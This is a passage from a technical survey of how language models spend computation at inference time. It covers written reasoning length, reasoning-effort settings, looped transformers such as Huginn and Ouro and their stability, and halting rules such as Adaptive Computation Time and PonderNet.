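Some of this waste would make sense if the model had already reached its answer before writing the reasoning. Vankov and colleagues' finding that gpt-oss-120b did nearly as well with no reasoning fits this idea. So does *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025), in which a reasoning model skipped its thinking stage and made several short attempts instead. It solved 36.4% of the problems in MiniF2F, a set of mathematical statements to prove, while a single attempt with full reasoning solved 34.8% and used about four times as many tokens. Making several attempts works for formal proofs because a program can pick out a correct one.

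Both results show that a model can often reach the same answer without writing out its steps. When it does write them, it may still use them to work out the answer, so the results don't establish that it had chosen the answer beforehand. To test that directly, researchers would have to decode the answer from the model's activations before the reasoning begins, then check whether the reasoning ever changes it.

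On harder problems, models often reach the right answer only during the reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 solved about twice as many of Greenblatt's competition problems with written reasoning as without it, so a single pass was not enough for about half of the problems it solved with reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues found that on moderately difficult puzzles, correct solutions tended to appear late in the reasoning, after several wrong ones. However, the written steps may not accurately reflect the model's computation. De Varda told MIT News that they often contain errors or nonsense even when the final answer is right.

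### Effort on the hardest puzzles

The most disputed evidence that models allocate computation badly comes from problems near the limit of what they can solve. Shojaee and colleagues tested models on four puzzles whose difficulty could be raised step by step, including the Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing. They took 25 samples per model at each puzzle size and let the main models write up to 64,000 tokens. The models wrote more as the puzzles grew, until accuracy fell to nearly zero. At about the same point, they began to write less, with plenty of tokens left. The drop was largest in OpenAI's o3-mini and smaller in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Giving the models the solution method in the prompt did not help.

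*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, blamed the design of the experiment. The Hanoi task requires a complete list of moves. At about ten tokens per move, the solution for 13 disks takes some 82,000 tokens, which exceeds the limit. Models sometimes cut the list short and wrote that this was to save space. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, so the models had received zero on unsolvable puzzles.

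The objection about River Crossing was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues restricted that analysis to fewer than six pairs in a revised version, but they replied that models already failed at three pairs. The token limit explains less of the Tower of Hanoi results, because most models failed before nine disks, well within the limit, as Lawsen concedes. With eight disks, which need 255 moves, the first illegal move typically came after about 40. Lawsen's request for a program is also a different test, because a model can recall the textbook Hanoi program without being able to carry out the moves reliably.

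In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues repeated both puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. To avoid long outputs, they asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time. The model still failed at around eight disks. The number of tokens per request rose while the model could solve the puzzle and fell once it could not, so the output limit alone does not explain the original pattern.

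The results on River Crossing were very different, with the token count following the puzzle's difficulty rather than its size. When only solvable versions were used, the model got 100 pairs across in a boat for four without much effort. It struggled with four and five pairs in a boat for three, where there are very few ways to succeed, and it also wrote the most on those versions. This is about as clear a case of good allocation as the puzzle studies offer.

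It is harder to judge whether the models were wrong to write fewer tokens on the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles than on smaller ones. This was a mistake only if they could have solved the puzzles by continuing, and nobody in this exchange tested that by making them continue. All the models involved date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones probably fail only on larger puzzles, if they fail at all.

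### Ways to set the amount of reasoning

Early methods decided from outside the model how much computation it should use. In 2024, Snell and colleagues estimated how hard each question was for a model and used that estimate to choose between revising one answer and searching among several. This could match the simpler method of generating many answers and keeping the best, with about a quarter of the computation. The s1 project (Muennighoff and colleagues, 2025) used a cruder control. Its software cut reasoning short by inserting the marker that ends it, or extended reasoning by replacing that marker with the word "Wait", after which the model often checked its work.

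Commercial models give users some control over how much reasoning they do. Laurent (2026), in *Reasoning Tokens and Thinking Budgets*, lists effort levels at OpenAI, a token budget for Google's Gemini 2.5, and an adaptive effort setting with which Anthropic is replacing its own token budget. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, a study of how agents respond to the way choices are presented, reports that moving GPT-5 from minimal to low effort multiplied its cost by nearly 30, and moving it to medium effort multiplied it by about 100. Presentation can also affect spending. Gemini 2.5 Pro cost about three times as much when the researchers added a default option to the same kind of choice.

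Raising reasoning effort near the top of its range often brings little benefit. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports that moving OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from high to extra-high effort on a set of difficult science questions raised reasoning's share of its token cost from 77% to 86% but improved accuracy only slightly.

A user's effort setting applies to every question alike, so the model still determines how many tokens to use on each one. Hu and Wang found that token counts in two gpt-oss models matched human response times equally well at low, medium and high effort. They conclude that the setting limits the number of tokens and that training determines how the model allocates them within that limit. But the setting hardly changed the number of tokens used on arithmetic, so this is a weak test of what happens when effort varies substantially.

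Training can also teach a model directly when to reason. Shim and colleagues start by running the original model several times on each training problem, recording its success rate and its average number of tokens. They then train it by reinforcement learning, with a bonus for correct answers that shrinks as the answer gets longer:

bonus factor = exp(−a × T / τ)

Here T is the number of tokens in the new attempt, τ is the original model's average for that problem, and a is 0.9 times its success rate. For a new attempt of average length, the factor is 0.41 if the original model always solved the problem and 0.91 if it succeeded one time in ten. At twice the average length, the factors are 0.17 and 0.84. A model that reasons at length therefore loses most of its bonus on easy problems but very little on hard ones. A correct immediate answer always gets the full bonus. During training, the software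 makes the model try immediate answers and long reasoning equally often, so that the model learns what each can achieve.

The trained model reasoned at length on about 20% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and over 70% of the hardest. On the easiest level, it averaged 619 tokens, down from 1,199, and answered 95.8% of problems correctly. Not every other system trained to choose between short and long answers learned to reason more on harder problems, and one used nearly the same amount of computation at every level.

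The effect on accuracy is less impressive than it first appears because the models have 1.5 billion weights, a problem counts as solved if any of three attempts is correct, and GSM-Plus consists of altered primary-school problems.

| Model | GSM-Plus | Tokens | AIME 2024 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.4% | 590 | 46.0% | 14,195 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning (DeepScaleR) | 85.4% | 1,358 | 58.0% | 8,473 |
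| Learned choice of whether to reason (AdaptThink) | 83.6% | 716 | 44.7% | 5,806 |
| When2Think | 85.7% | 1,052 | 56.0% | 10,236 |

When2Think beat the original model by ten points on AIME with 28% fewer tokens. But ordinary reinforcement learning on the same training problems did about as well with even fewer tokens, so When2Think's special bonus probably isn't what raised the score. When2Think did have an advantage on easier problems, where it matched ordinary training with 23% fewer tokens. On AIME, it reasoned at length on every problem, so the choice between short and long answers didn't affect the result. In a larger model with 7 billion weights, the method increased the number of tokens used on AIME.

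Tu and colleagues control the length of reasoning without retraining the model. They fit a simple formula that estimates how difficult the rest of the problem is from the model's activations at the end of each paragraph of reasoning. When the estimate is low, the software makes words such as "wait" less likely, and when it is high, the software leaves the model freer to reconsider. With a 7-billion-parameter model, this cut tokens by 16% to 39% on six mathematics benchmarks without lowering accuracy on any of them. The activations therefore contain useful information about when to stop. However, they define difficulty as the amount of reasoning the model has left to write, so the formula can detect that a model has nearly finished but cannot determine whether a problem needs another 5,000 tokens or the model would merely write that many.

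## Running the same layers more than once

A looped transformer sends the output of some of its layers back through the same layers, which adds serial steps before it produces a token. This could help with two-hop questions, because a fact that the model recalls too late to use in one pass is available from the start of the next.

Dehghani and colleagues introduced the Universal Transformer in 2018. It applied one shared block of layers repeatedly and used a learned rule to decide when to stop. According to *Closing the Loop* (2026), most looped models use a construction from the Universal Transformer. For years, researchers tested the idea mostly on small models. In 2025, two groups trained the looped language models Huginn and Ouro, which have billions of weights and differ in how their loops are built and trained.

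### The parts of a looped transformer

In the design that Huginn uses, input layers first turn the text into an embedding e, with one list of numbers for each position. A shared block then updates a second set of lists, the state s, for r rounds. Output layers turn the final state into probabilities for the next token:

e = P(x)

s(i + 1) = R(e, s(i)), for r rounds

p = C(s(r))

Here x is the text so far, P is the input layers, R is the shared block and C is the output layers. R uses the same weights in every round, so extra rounds add FLOPs and serial depth but no weights. They also don't lengthen the text, whereas a written chain of thought takes up more of the context as it grows, as *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) points out.

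An old method for finding square roots shows why the block receives e again in every round. The method finds the square root of 10 by starting with any positive guess s and repeatedly replacing it with the average of s and 10/s. If the first guess is 1, the next four are 5.5, 3.66, 3.20 and 3.162, the last of which is correct to three decimal places. A first guess of 20 takes one more round to reach the same answer.

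Designers want a network to have this property so that its result depends on the question and not on where the loop began. But the method works only because the number 10 enters the calculation in every round. If the input were used only as the starting state, a loop that reached the same result from every start would give the same answer to every question. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) makes the same argument with gradient descent, which improves a solution in small steps and needs the data at each step.

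### Huginn

Geiping and colleagues' model, Huginn, has 3.5 billion weights in two input layers, four shared layers and two output layers. When the shared layers run 32 times, a prediction passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, more than the 100 or so that Vegesna and Dahal attribute to leading models.

During training, the software picked the number of rounds at random. The average was 32, with most draws lower and a few much higher. The shared block therefore had to produce a usable state wherever the loop ended. To save memory, the researchers traced errors back through only the last eight rounds when adjusting the weights. The input layers were still trained at every step because their output, e, enters each of those rounds.

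The training text contained about 800 billion tokens, with a large share of code and mathematics. Two earlier attempts to train the model failed. In one, each round made the states at different positions more alike, until they were the same for every token. In the other, the block learned not to use the incoming state, so 32 rounds gave no better predictions than one. The third attempt succeeded with a different arrangement of normalising operations and a lower learning rate, which made each weight adjustment smaller.

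Geiping and colleagues also trained a twin with the same layers but no loop, on 180 billion tokens. In their results, SciQ and ARC-Challenge are sets of science questions, and SciQ depends more on simple recall:

| Model | Training tokens | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twin without a loop | 180 billion | 1.8% | 27.0% | 73.2% |
| Huginn, 32 rounds | 180 billion | 9.0% | 29.2% | 80.6% |
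| Huginn, 1 round | 800 billion | 0.0% | 24.1% | 47.1% |
| Huginn, 32 rounds | 800 billion | 34.8% | 38.2% | 93.5% |

With one round, Huginn hardly improved between 180 billion and 800 billion tokens of training, so nearly everything it learned in that time depended on running the loop more than once. The comparison with its twin is limited because it matches the number of weights and the amount of training text but not the computation. At 32 rounds, Huginn does about 14 times as much computation per prediction as the twin, which is as much as an ordinary model with 50 billion weights.

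Some tasks benefit from more rounds than others. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most sensible ending for a passage. Geiping and colleagues report that Huginn nearly reaches its best HellaSwag score after eight rounds, while its maths and coding scores keep rising. (Their main results table lists 45% on HellaSwag at eight rounds and 65% at 32, which seems to contradict this, but the table probably mixes two scoring rules.) On ARC-Challenge, Huginn stops improving after 8 to 12 rounds if the prompt contains only the question. It improves for about 20 rounds with one worked example in the prompt, and for about 32 with 25 to 50 examples. Extra rounds seem to help when there is more material to process.

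Under more lenient marking, Huginn scored 42% on GSM8K. OLMo-7B, an ordinary model with twice as many weights, scored 7%, but a later version of OLMo-7B, trained on five times as much text as Huginn, scored 66%. The models wrote out their reasoning in these tests, so Huginn's loop added to a chain of thought rather than replacing it.

### Ouro

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler loop. The Ouro models run the whole stack of layers and pass its output straight back to the first layer, with no separate input and output layers and no fresh copy of the input. The smaller model has 1.4 billion weights in 24 layers, and the larger has 2.6 billion in 48. The researchers made the larger model by duplicating the smaller one's layers partway through training.

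Both Ouro models trained on 7.7 trillion tokens, nearly ten times as many as Huginn. The researchers began with eight rounds, but the prediction error repeatedly jumped, so after three trillion tokens they cut the number to four. Four rounds give the models effective depths of 96 and 192 layers. Ouro also has a learned exit gate, which can end the loop early.

Zhu and colleagues compared Ouro at four rounds with ordinary models, including Alibaba's Qwen3 series. MMLU is a broad set of exam questions:

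| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B | 67.4% | 78.9% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 73.2% | 72.9% | 59.6% |
| Ouro 2.6B | 74.6% | 81.6% | 90.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 76.6% | 83.1% | 62.3% |

On many benchmarks, Ouro matches models with about three times as many weights, but it doesn't use less computation per prediction. Running 2.6 billion weights four times takes about as much computation as running 10.4 billion once. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Loop the Loopies!* that the fair comparison is therefore with an ordinary model of about that size.

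But Ouro 2.6B used only about 30% as much training computation as Qwen3 8B, according to a rough estimate from weights, rounds and tokens, because the Qwen3 models were trained on 36 trillion tokens. Ouro's later training stages also included many questions with worked answers, which may explain much of its large lead on MATH-500. Ouro has no such lead among the versions that write a long chain of thought. On the 2025 AIME competition, Ouro 2.6B scored 50%, compared with 51% for Qwen3 4B and 67% for Qwen3 8B.

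In a controlled experiment in the same paper, looped and ordinary models stored about the same amount of factual knowledge, roughly two bits per weight, but the looped models were much better at combining facts. One would expect this if a second run lets early layers process results from later ones.

Running Ouro for more rounds than it used in training doesn't help. In *Agreement Rather Than Normalisation Keeps Depth Reusable in Looped Language Models*, Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) tested Ouro 2.6B on small Boolean circuits, where guessing gives 50% accuracy. It scored 53% with one round, 64% with four and 58% with 32.

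*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) reports a related pattern across eight open models. Models that only carry their state forward, as Ouro does, predicted text best within their trained number of rounds. Those that receive the input again each round improved or levelled off when they ran longer.

### What a round is worth

A looped model that runs a block of k layers L times has the same number of weights as an ordinary k-layer network but does L times the computation. It does the same computation as an ordinary kL-layer network with 1/L of the weights. Looped models usually beat the k-layer network but usually lose to the kL-layer network, at least on prediction error. *Closing the Loop* also finds that recent looped models mostly do worse than ordinary ones at equal computation.

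Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, looped a four-layer block up to 12 times and compared it with ordinary networks of up to 48 layers. Accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount for both each time the depth doubled. On a group of simple reasoning tasks, the rise from looping was 1.19 times the rise from adding new layers, even though looping added no weights. However, the looped models had higher prediction error than ordinary ones that used the same amount of computation, and they did worse on questions that test stored knowledge.

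Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, put a number on the value of a round. All their main models run 20 layers per prediction, including two input and two output layers. The middle 16 are either all different or consist of 8, 4 or 2 layers that run two, four or eight times. From 116 training runs, they fitted a formula for prediction error:

error = E + A × (N₁ + rᵠ × N₂)^(−α) + B × D^(−β)

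N₁ is the number of weights that run once, N₂ is the number in the loop, r is the number of rounds and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are fitted constants, and φ is the one that matters here. If φ were 1, running a block four times would help as much as running four different blocks, and if it were 0, the extra rounds would not help at all.

The best-fitting exponent was 0.46, so a block that runs four times is worth about 1.9 different blocks, and one that runs eight times is worth about 2.6. A looped model with 410 million weights and four rounds predicts text as well as an ordinary model with 580 million, but training it takes as much computation as training an ordinary model with one billion. The disadvantage did not shrink in a test with about 20 times the computation of the largest runs used in the fit.

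The exponent depends on the design, though, and rose to 0.65 when Schwethelm and colleagues used hyperconnections, which carry two parallel copies of the state between rounds and mix them. They also found no consistent difference between looped and ordinary models on maths word problems, so their experiments neither confirm nor refute the reasoning advantage that Saunshi and colleagues reported.

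The clearest evidence on that question comes from larger models. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I*, trained looped models with 28 stored layers and an effective depth of 112. One ran its whole stack four times, like Ouro. Another, closer to Huginn, ran only its middle 12 layers, eight times. Ordinary models with 28 and 112 layers served as references, and all trained on the same 336 billion tokens. TriviaQA tests factual recall:

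| Benchmark | 28 layers, no loop | Whole stack, 4 rounds | Middle layers, 8 rounds | 112 layers, no loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 29.1% | 55.0% | 62.0% | 64.2% |
| MATH-500 | 12.8% | 20.8% | 32.8% | 47.6% |
| MMLU | 39.9% | 46.3% | 47.3% | 54.9% |
| TriviaQA | 25.2% | 28.5% | 28.6% | 38.8% |

Looping the middle layers closed 94% of the gap between the two ordinary models on GSM8K but only 25% on TriviaQA. Extra rounds can evidently provide much of the benefit of extra layers for calculation, but they add little capacity for storing facts. This helps explain why Schwethelm and colleagues got such a low exponent, since predicting ordinary text depends heavily on knowledge.

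The same researchers then gave the models experts, which add weights but not computation. On GSM8K, a looped model with 8 billion weights scored 83.6%, while an ordinary model with 32 billion weights and equal computation scored 80.8%. The ordinary model still led on seven of the ten benchmarks, including TriviaQA by eight points.

Loops look much better when models with the same number of weights are compared. *Parcae* (Prairie, Novack and colleagues, 2026) looped the middle third of a model's layers eight times. With 770 million weights, the looped model scored 25.1 on the Core collection of benchmarks, almost the same as an ordinary model with 1.3 billion (25.4). But running a third of the layers eight times takes about 3.3 times as much computation as running every layer once. The larger ordinary model takes only about 1.7 times as much as that single run, so the looped model used roughly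 twice the computation for nearly the same score. That may be worthwhile on a phone with little memory, but not in a data centre where computation is the main cost.

Prairie and colleagues also asked how to divide a training budget between rounds and tokens when the number of weights is fixed. They found that the best number of rounds grows with the budget to the power 0.40 and the best number of tokens to the power 0.78, so a tenfold budget calls for about 2.5 times as many rounds and six times as much text. With small budgets, models without a loop generally scored higher on Core because they could be trained on more text. With the largest budgets, looped models scored one or two points higher. These results are consistent with the exponent of 0.46 because Schwethelm and colleagues allowed the ordinary model to have more weights.

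Gao and colleagues report an unusual result, that looping improves performance at equal training time. They started from an ordinary design with 48 layers and 30 billion weights, halved the number of layers and ran each one twice. This freed memory, so each processor could handle twice as much text at once and worked more efficiently. They used the time saved to enlarge the reduced model to 20 billion weights. They report that the resulting model, Loopie, performs substantially better than the original design and trains in about the same time. However, Loopie does about 1.42 times as much arithmetic per token, so the comparison is at equal training time on their hardware, not at equal FLOPs.

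Loopie runs its layers in the order 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, whereas Ouro's order is 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3. In a smaller version of Loopie, repeating each layer immediately gave better benchmark scores after about 1.2 trillion tokens of training. This order adds depth, but a result from layer 3 never returns to layer 1, so an earlier layer still can't use a fact that only becomes available in a later one.

### Why loops become unstable

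Small effects build up when the same operation runs many times. A simplified version of one round shows how:

s(i + 1) = a × s(i) + b × e

If a is 1.1, anything in the state grows 21-fold in 32 rounds. If a is 0.9, the starting state fades to 3% of its size in that time, and s settles near 10 × b × e, which depends only on the input. In a real network, a is a large table of numbers, and whether the state grows or fades depends on the most that this table can stretch it over repeated rounds.

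Prairie and colleagues measured this factor during training and found that it stayed below 1 in runs that succeeded and reached 1 or more in runs that failed. Simply adding e to the state fixes the factor at 1, while Huginn's method of combining them puts no limit on it. Parcae gives each number in the state its own multiplier of the form exp(−c), with c always positive, so the multiplier always lies between 0 and 1.

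Parcae trained successfully at all five learning rates the researchers tried, while the unconstrained version worked only at the lowest. The simplified equation leaves out attention and everything else the layers do, so a multiplier below 1 doesn't guarantee stability. Prairie and colleagues also had to normalise e to prevent jumps in error late in training.

Another remedy is to shrink what each round adds to the state. Designers of deep networks often scale each layer's contribution by 1/√L, where L is the number of layers. *On the Residual Scaling of Looped Transformers* argues that a loop of L rounds needs the smaller factor 1/L. A likely reason is that updates from different layers point in different directions and partly cancel out, while updates from a repeated block tend to point in the same direction and add up.

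A loop can also fail without its state growing much. Ouro normalises its state after every round. When Viakhirev and colleagues removed this step from the finished models, accuracy on the circuits fell to zero by the fourth round, although the state never grew to much more than twice the size it had after the first. They also trained small models without the step from the start. These did no worse than models that had it, and did better when run for more or fewer rounds than in training. A trained model seems to depend on its loop keeping the steps it was trained with, whether or not they include normalisation.

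Much of the 2026 work is on making the state settle toward a fixed point, which is a state that another round leaves unchanged, such as 3.162… in the square-root method. A model near a fixed point can run more rounds without harm. In *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026), Huang, Shi and colleagues trained a model that always ran five rounds and traced errors back through all of them. Running it for 64 rounds raised its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by more than 25%. When they traced errors back through only the last two rounds, perplexity rose by at most 2%.

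Fixed points also explain why the shortcut in Huginn's training works. Suppose the state has settled and each round halves the effect of any small change made earlier. The last four rounds then account for 94% of the total adjustment to the weights, so leaving out the earlier rounds makes little difference.

Schwethelm and colleagues found, however, that the shortcut lowered φ from 0.45 to 0.38 in their models, although predictions improved because they used the saved computation to train on more text. They traced errors through only one, two or four rounds, which may have been too few. Huang and colleagues came within 1% of the perplexity of full training when they traced errors through at least four rounds and used a random number of rounds in training.

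How the number of rounds is chosen in training also affects accuracy. A model that always trains with five rounds predicts best at five and gets worse quickly with more or fewer. Choosing the number at random, as in Huginn's training, produces a model that works over a wide range but is somewhat less accurate at five. Huang and colleagues let training adjust the probability of each number of rounds, favouring those that predict well while keeping some variety. Their largest model, with 1.6 billion weights, had 6% higher perplexity than an ordinary model with the same depth and about the same training computation, compared with a 14% gap for their smallest.

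Feeding the input in again has mixed effects. In Part I, it raised scores on two coding benchmarks by four to five points, probably because the model kept access to the specification in the prompt. But it lowered scores on GSM8K by 2.5 points and on MATH-500 by 3.6. Huang and colleagues suggest that the state needs to move away from the input during a calculation, and that repeated injection pulls it back. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences of this size could be partly due to chance.

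Part II changes how the model injects the input. The old state can contain a component that lies along the input's direction, and this component strengthens or cancels the new copy. Part II removes it before each injection, so every round receives the input at the same strength. This lowered perplexity by 0.3% to 1.4% compared with Parcae's method.

### Deeper, but not adaptive

Running layers a preset number of times makes a network deeper, but doesn't adjust the amount of computation to each token's difficulty. Loopie runs every layer twice for every token. At 32 rounds, Huginn uses 132 layers for every token. Huginn trains with random numbers of rounds, but these don't depend on how hard the text is. A preset loop is also still subject to the TC0 limit, because it is equivalent to a deeper network with a fixed number of layers.

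A user can raise the number of rounds for a hard question, but training limits how much this helps. Prairie and colleagues found that prediction error in their models falls with the number of rounds T according to

error(T) = floor + Z × exp(−z × T / μ)

where μ is the average number of rounds in training, and Z and z are fitted constants. Most of the improvement comes by the time T reaches μ. Running a model for 16 rounds after training it with an average of eight therefore gains very little. The floor itself is lower for models that train with more rounds, but those models also need more rounds to get close to it.

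A single setting for a whole text also fits its individual tokens poorly. Huang and colleagues tracked when the state at each position in Huginn stopped changing by more than 2% per round. Some tokens settled in far fewer rounds than others, and later tokens often settled in fewer rounds than earlier ones. Position in the text explained very little of the difference (correlation 0.14), so a schedule based on position would not identify the tokens that need more rounds.

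## How a network decides when to stop

A looped network can run its block any number of times, and no preset number suits every token, so a halting rule uses the network's internal values to decide when to stop. Some rules rely on a trained component, usually called a gate, while others measure the network's confidence or how much its state is still changing.

### Adaptive Computation Time

Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, let a recurrent network update its state several times before reading the next input. After each update n, an extra unit produces a halting score h(n) between 0 and 1. The network adds up the scores and stops at the first step N where the total reaches 0.99. Each earlier step's output gets its own score as its weight, and the last step gets the remainder R:

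R = 1 − [h(1) + … + h(N − 1)]

output = h(1) × y(1) + … + h(N − 1) × y(N − 1) + R × y(N)

Here y(n) is the output after step n. Suppose the scores are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. The total goes from 0.2 to 0.5 to 1.1, so the network stops at step 3. R is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the three outputs get weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5.

Left alone, a network trained this way tends to compute for as long as it can. Graves therefore added a time penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

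loss = error + τ × (N + R)

In the example, the penalised quantity N + R is 3 + 0.5 = 3.5. The weight τ sets how much an extra step must lower the error to be worth taking, and the problem doesn't determine what τ should be. The error must fall by roughly 0.001 if τ is 0.001, and by roughly 0.1 if τ is 0.1.

Graves tested this on parity, where the network receives a list of up to 64 values and must determine whether the number of 1s is odd. Without adaptive computation, it was wrong almost 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With the penalty τ at 0.03 or below, the average error fell below 5%. When the penalty was too high, the network took about the same number of steps on every list and failed on the long ones. With some of the lowest penalties, the number of steps rose sharply on lists of more than about 32 values, which suggests that the network had learned an inefficient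 method.

The cost also jumps, as a graph in *Probabilistic Adaptive Computation Time* (2017) shows. If the second score in the example rises from 0.3 to 0.78, the network still takes three steps, and the cost falls smoothly to 3.02. At 0.79, the total reaches 0.99 after two steps, and the cost drops to 2.8. The training calculation does not account for this drop because it treats N as constant.

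Penalizing the expected number of steps would avoid the jump, but Graves found that networks learned to get around this penalty. They put most of the weight on the first step, which kept the expected number low, but made the last step's output values so large that they still dominated the weighted average.

The networks often took more steps on harder problems. When adding numbers, the most efficient networks took about one step per digit. But on a task that chained logical operations, some networks took more than ten steps even in the easiest case, a single operation. On Wikipedia text, which the network predicted one character at a time, the extra steps barely improved the predictions. It took more steps at spaces, commas and full stops, but not at random ID numbers, which more computation doesn't make easier to predict. As with written reasoning, the number of steps should depend on how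 much another step would help rather than on how hard the prediction is.

### PonderNet

Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, kept the halting unit but changed the meaning of its score. The score λ(n) is now the chance of stopping at step n, given that the network has not stopped already. The overall chance of stopping there is

p(n) = λ(n) × [1 − λ(1)] × … × [1 − λ(n − 1)]

The same three scores then give different results:

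| Step | Score | Weight in Graves's method | Chance of stopping here (PonderNet) | Chance of having stopped by now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.336 | 0.776 |

The remaining 22.4% goes to later steps. After training, the network decides at random whether to stop at each step, using these chances, and gives the output of the step where it stops. Training minimises

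loss = p(1) × error(1) + … + p(N) × error(N) + β × KL(p, prior)

KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The prior is a geometric distribution, which has the same chance of stopping at every step, so a chance of 0.1 gives an average of ten steps. N now only limits how many steps the training calculation covers.

This fixes several problems. The expected number of steps changes smoothly with the scores, so the training calculation no longer has to leave out a jump. The loss averages the errors of each step rather than their outputs, so inflating the last output doesn't lower it. The designer also picks a typical number of steps, which is much easier to interpret than τ.

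On parity, Banino and colleagues found that Graves's method worked for only a few values of τ, and even then its results varied a lot between runs. PonderNet failed only when the prior's average was about one step. When the prior averaged ten steps, PonderNet settled on about three, so the prior's influence is fairly weak. After training on lists with up to 48 values, PonderNet was almost perfect on lists with 49 to 96, while Graves's method did no better than guessing. PonderNet's average rose to five steps on these longer lists.

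### Ouro's exit gate

The looped language model Ouro uses PonderNet's formula for up to four rounds, with a gate that computes each score from the state at the end of the round. Ouro stops at the first round where the formula's chance of having stopped by then reaches a threshold, rather than stopping at random. With the scores in the table, it would stop after round 2 at a threshold of 0.4 and after round 3 at a threshold of 0.5. A user can therefore trade accuracy for computation by changing the threshold, without retraining the model.

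Zhu and colleagues explain why the gate needs something to counteract a tendency to always pick the last round. Later rounds usually predict better, so training moves probability towards them. They then count for more in the loss, improve further and attract still more probability. To prevent this, the researchers reward spread:

loss = p(1) × error(1) + … + p(4) × error(4) − β × H(p)

H is the entropy of the four probabilities. It is zero when the model is certain to stop at a particular round and highest when all four are equally likely. Apart from a constant, the loss is PonderNet's with a uniform prior instead of the geometric prior, which favours stopping early.

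In a second stage, Zhu and colleagues freeze the model and train only the gate. For each token they measure I, the amount by which the latest round reduced the prediction error (or zero if it didn't), and turn it into a target for the chance of continuing:

target = 1 / (1 + exp(−50 × (I − 0.005)))

An improvement of 0.05 sets the target chance of continuing at about 0.90, and no improvement sets it at 0.44. Because I is never negative, the target chance of stopping never exceeds 0.56, which is a weak signal for a token that has nothing to gain from another round. The first round gets no target because there is no earlier round to compare it with.

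### A separate gate for each round

*AdaPonderLM* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) also lets each token stop separately, but stopping is permanent and the rule uses no probability distribution over rounds. After each round, the model computes its probabilities for the next token, averages the vocabulary's vectors using those probabilities, and adds the average to the token's input for another round. Before the addition, a gate multiplies the average by a score between 0 and 1. Once the score falls below 0.0001, the token stops, and later tokens attend to the results stored from its last round.

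Training penalises the average of the lowest 10% of gate scores, which pushes the least useful updates towards zero and leaves the others alone. Each round needs its own gate, because when Song and colleagues used one gate for all rounds, training often ended with nearly every token stopping at the first step or nearly none stopping.

The savings are modest. With 2.8 billion weights, the model uses 3.8 times the computation of a single ordinary pass, compared with 4 times for the version that always runs every round. The two predict text equally well, but the model averages 59.6% accuracy on nine benchmarks, down from 60.4% for the version that runs every round.

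Song and colleagues conclude that the gates give harder tokens more computation. In a 410-million-weight model, tokens that stopped at the fourth step did have the highest average prediction error, about 2.5. But tokens that stopped at the second step, not the first, had the lowest, about 1.0. Prediction error is also an imperfect measure of how much computation a token needs, since a random ID number has a high error and gains nothing from more computation.

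They also report that the learned gates beat fixed schedules at equal computation. But the fixed schedules seem to have used the gates' scores to pick which tokens to drop, and differed only in how many they dropped in each round. Comparing the gates with dropping tokens at random would better test whether the gates pick the right ones.

### Stopping when the state settles

A network can also do without a gate and stop when another round would change nothing. Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2019), in *Deep Equilibrium Models*, went further and dropped the idea of counting rounds. They define the network's output as the state z that satisfies

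z = f(z, x)

where x is the input and f is the repeated block. Running the block over and over is one way to find z, but any equation-solving method will do, such as Newton's method.

Starting from zero, repeatedly applying the one-number block f(z) = 0.5z + 3 gives 3, 4.5, 5.25 and so on towards 6, while solving z = 0.5z + 3 gives 6 directly. The block f(z) = 0.9z + 0.6 has the same solution but approaches it more slowly, taking 44 rounds to get within 1%, compared with seven for the first block. *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) points out that the number of rounds depends on how strongly the network pulls its state towards the solution as well as on how difficult the input is. A high number of rounds can therefore reflect slow convergence rather than a difficult input.

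Solving for the exact equilibrium isn't always worthwhile. *Revisiting Implicit Models* (2023) reports that networks that simply repeat shared layers can be faster and more accurate than deep equilibrium models on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset for classifying small images.

Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed-Point Reasoners*, return to repetition and use settling as the halting rule. After each round they compute

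r = largest change in any number of the state / largest number in the new state

and stop when r falls below a small tolerance. If every round brings any two states closer together, the loop is certain to settle. But a network that pulls its states together too strongly can't compute much, so the researchers start training with a strong pull and let the network adjust it.

Without that guarantee, a loop can circle the solution forever. The block f(z) = 6 − z has the solution 3, but a loop starting from 0 alternates between 6 and 0. Moving only halfway to each new value reaches 3 in one step. Movahedi and colleagues use the same remedy, taking smaller steps whenever r has stopped improving for several rounds. On hard sudoku puzzles, their model used more rounds for the harder ones and did better, with less computation, than a similar small network whose halting rule is derived from Graves's.

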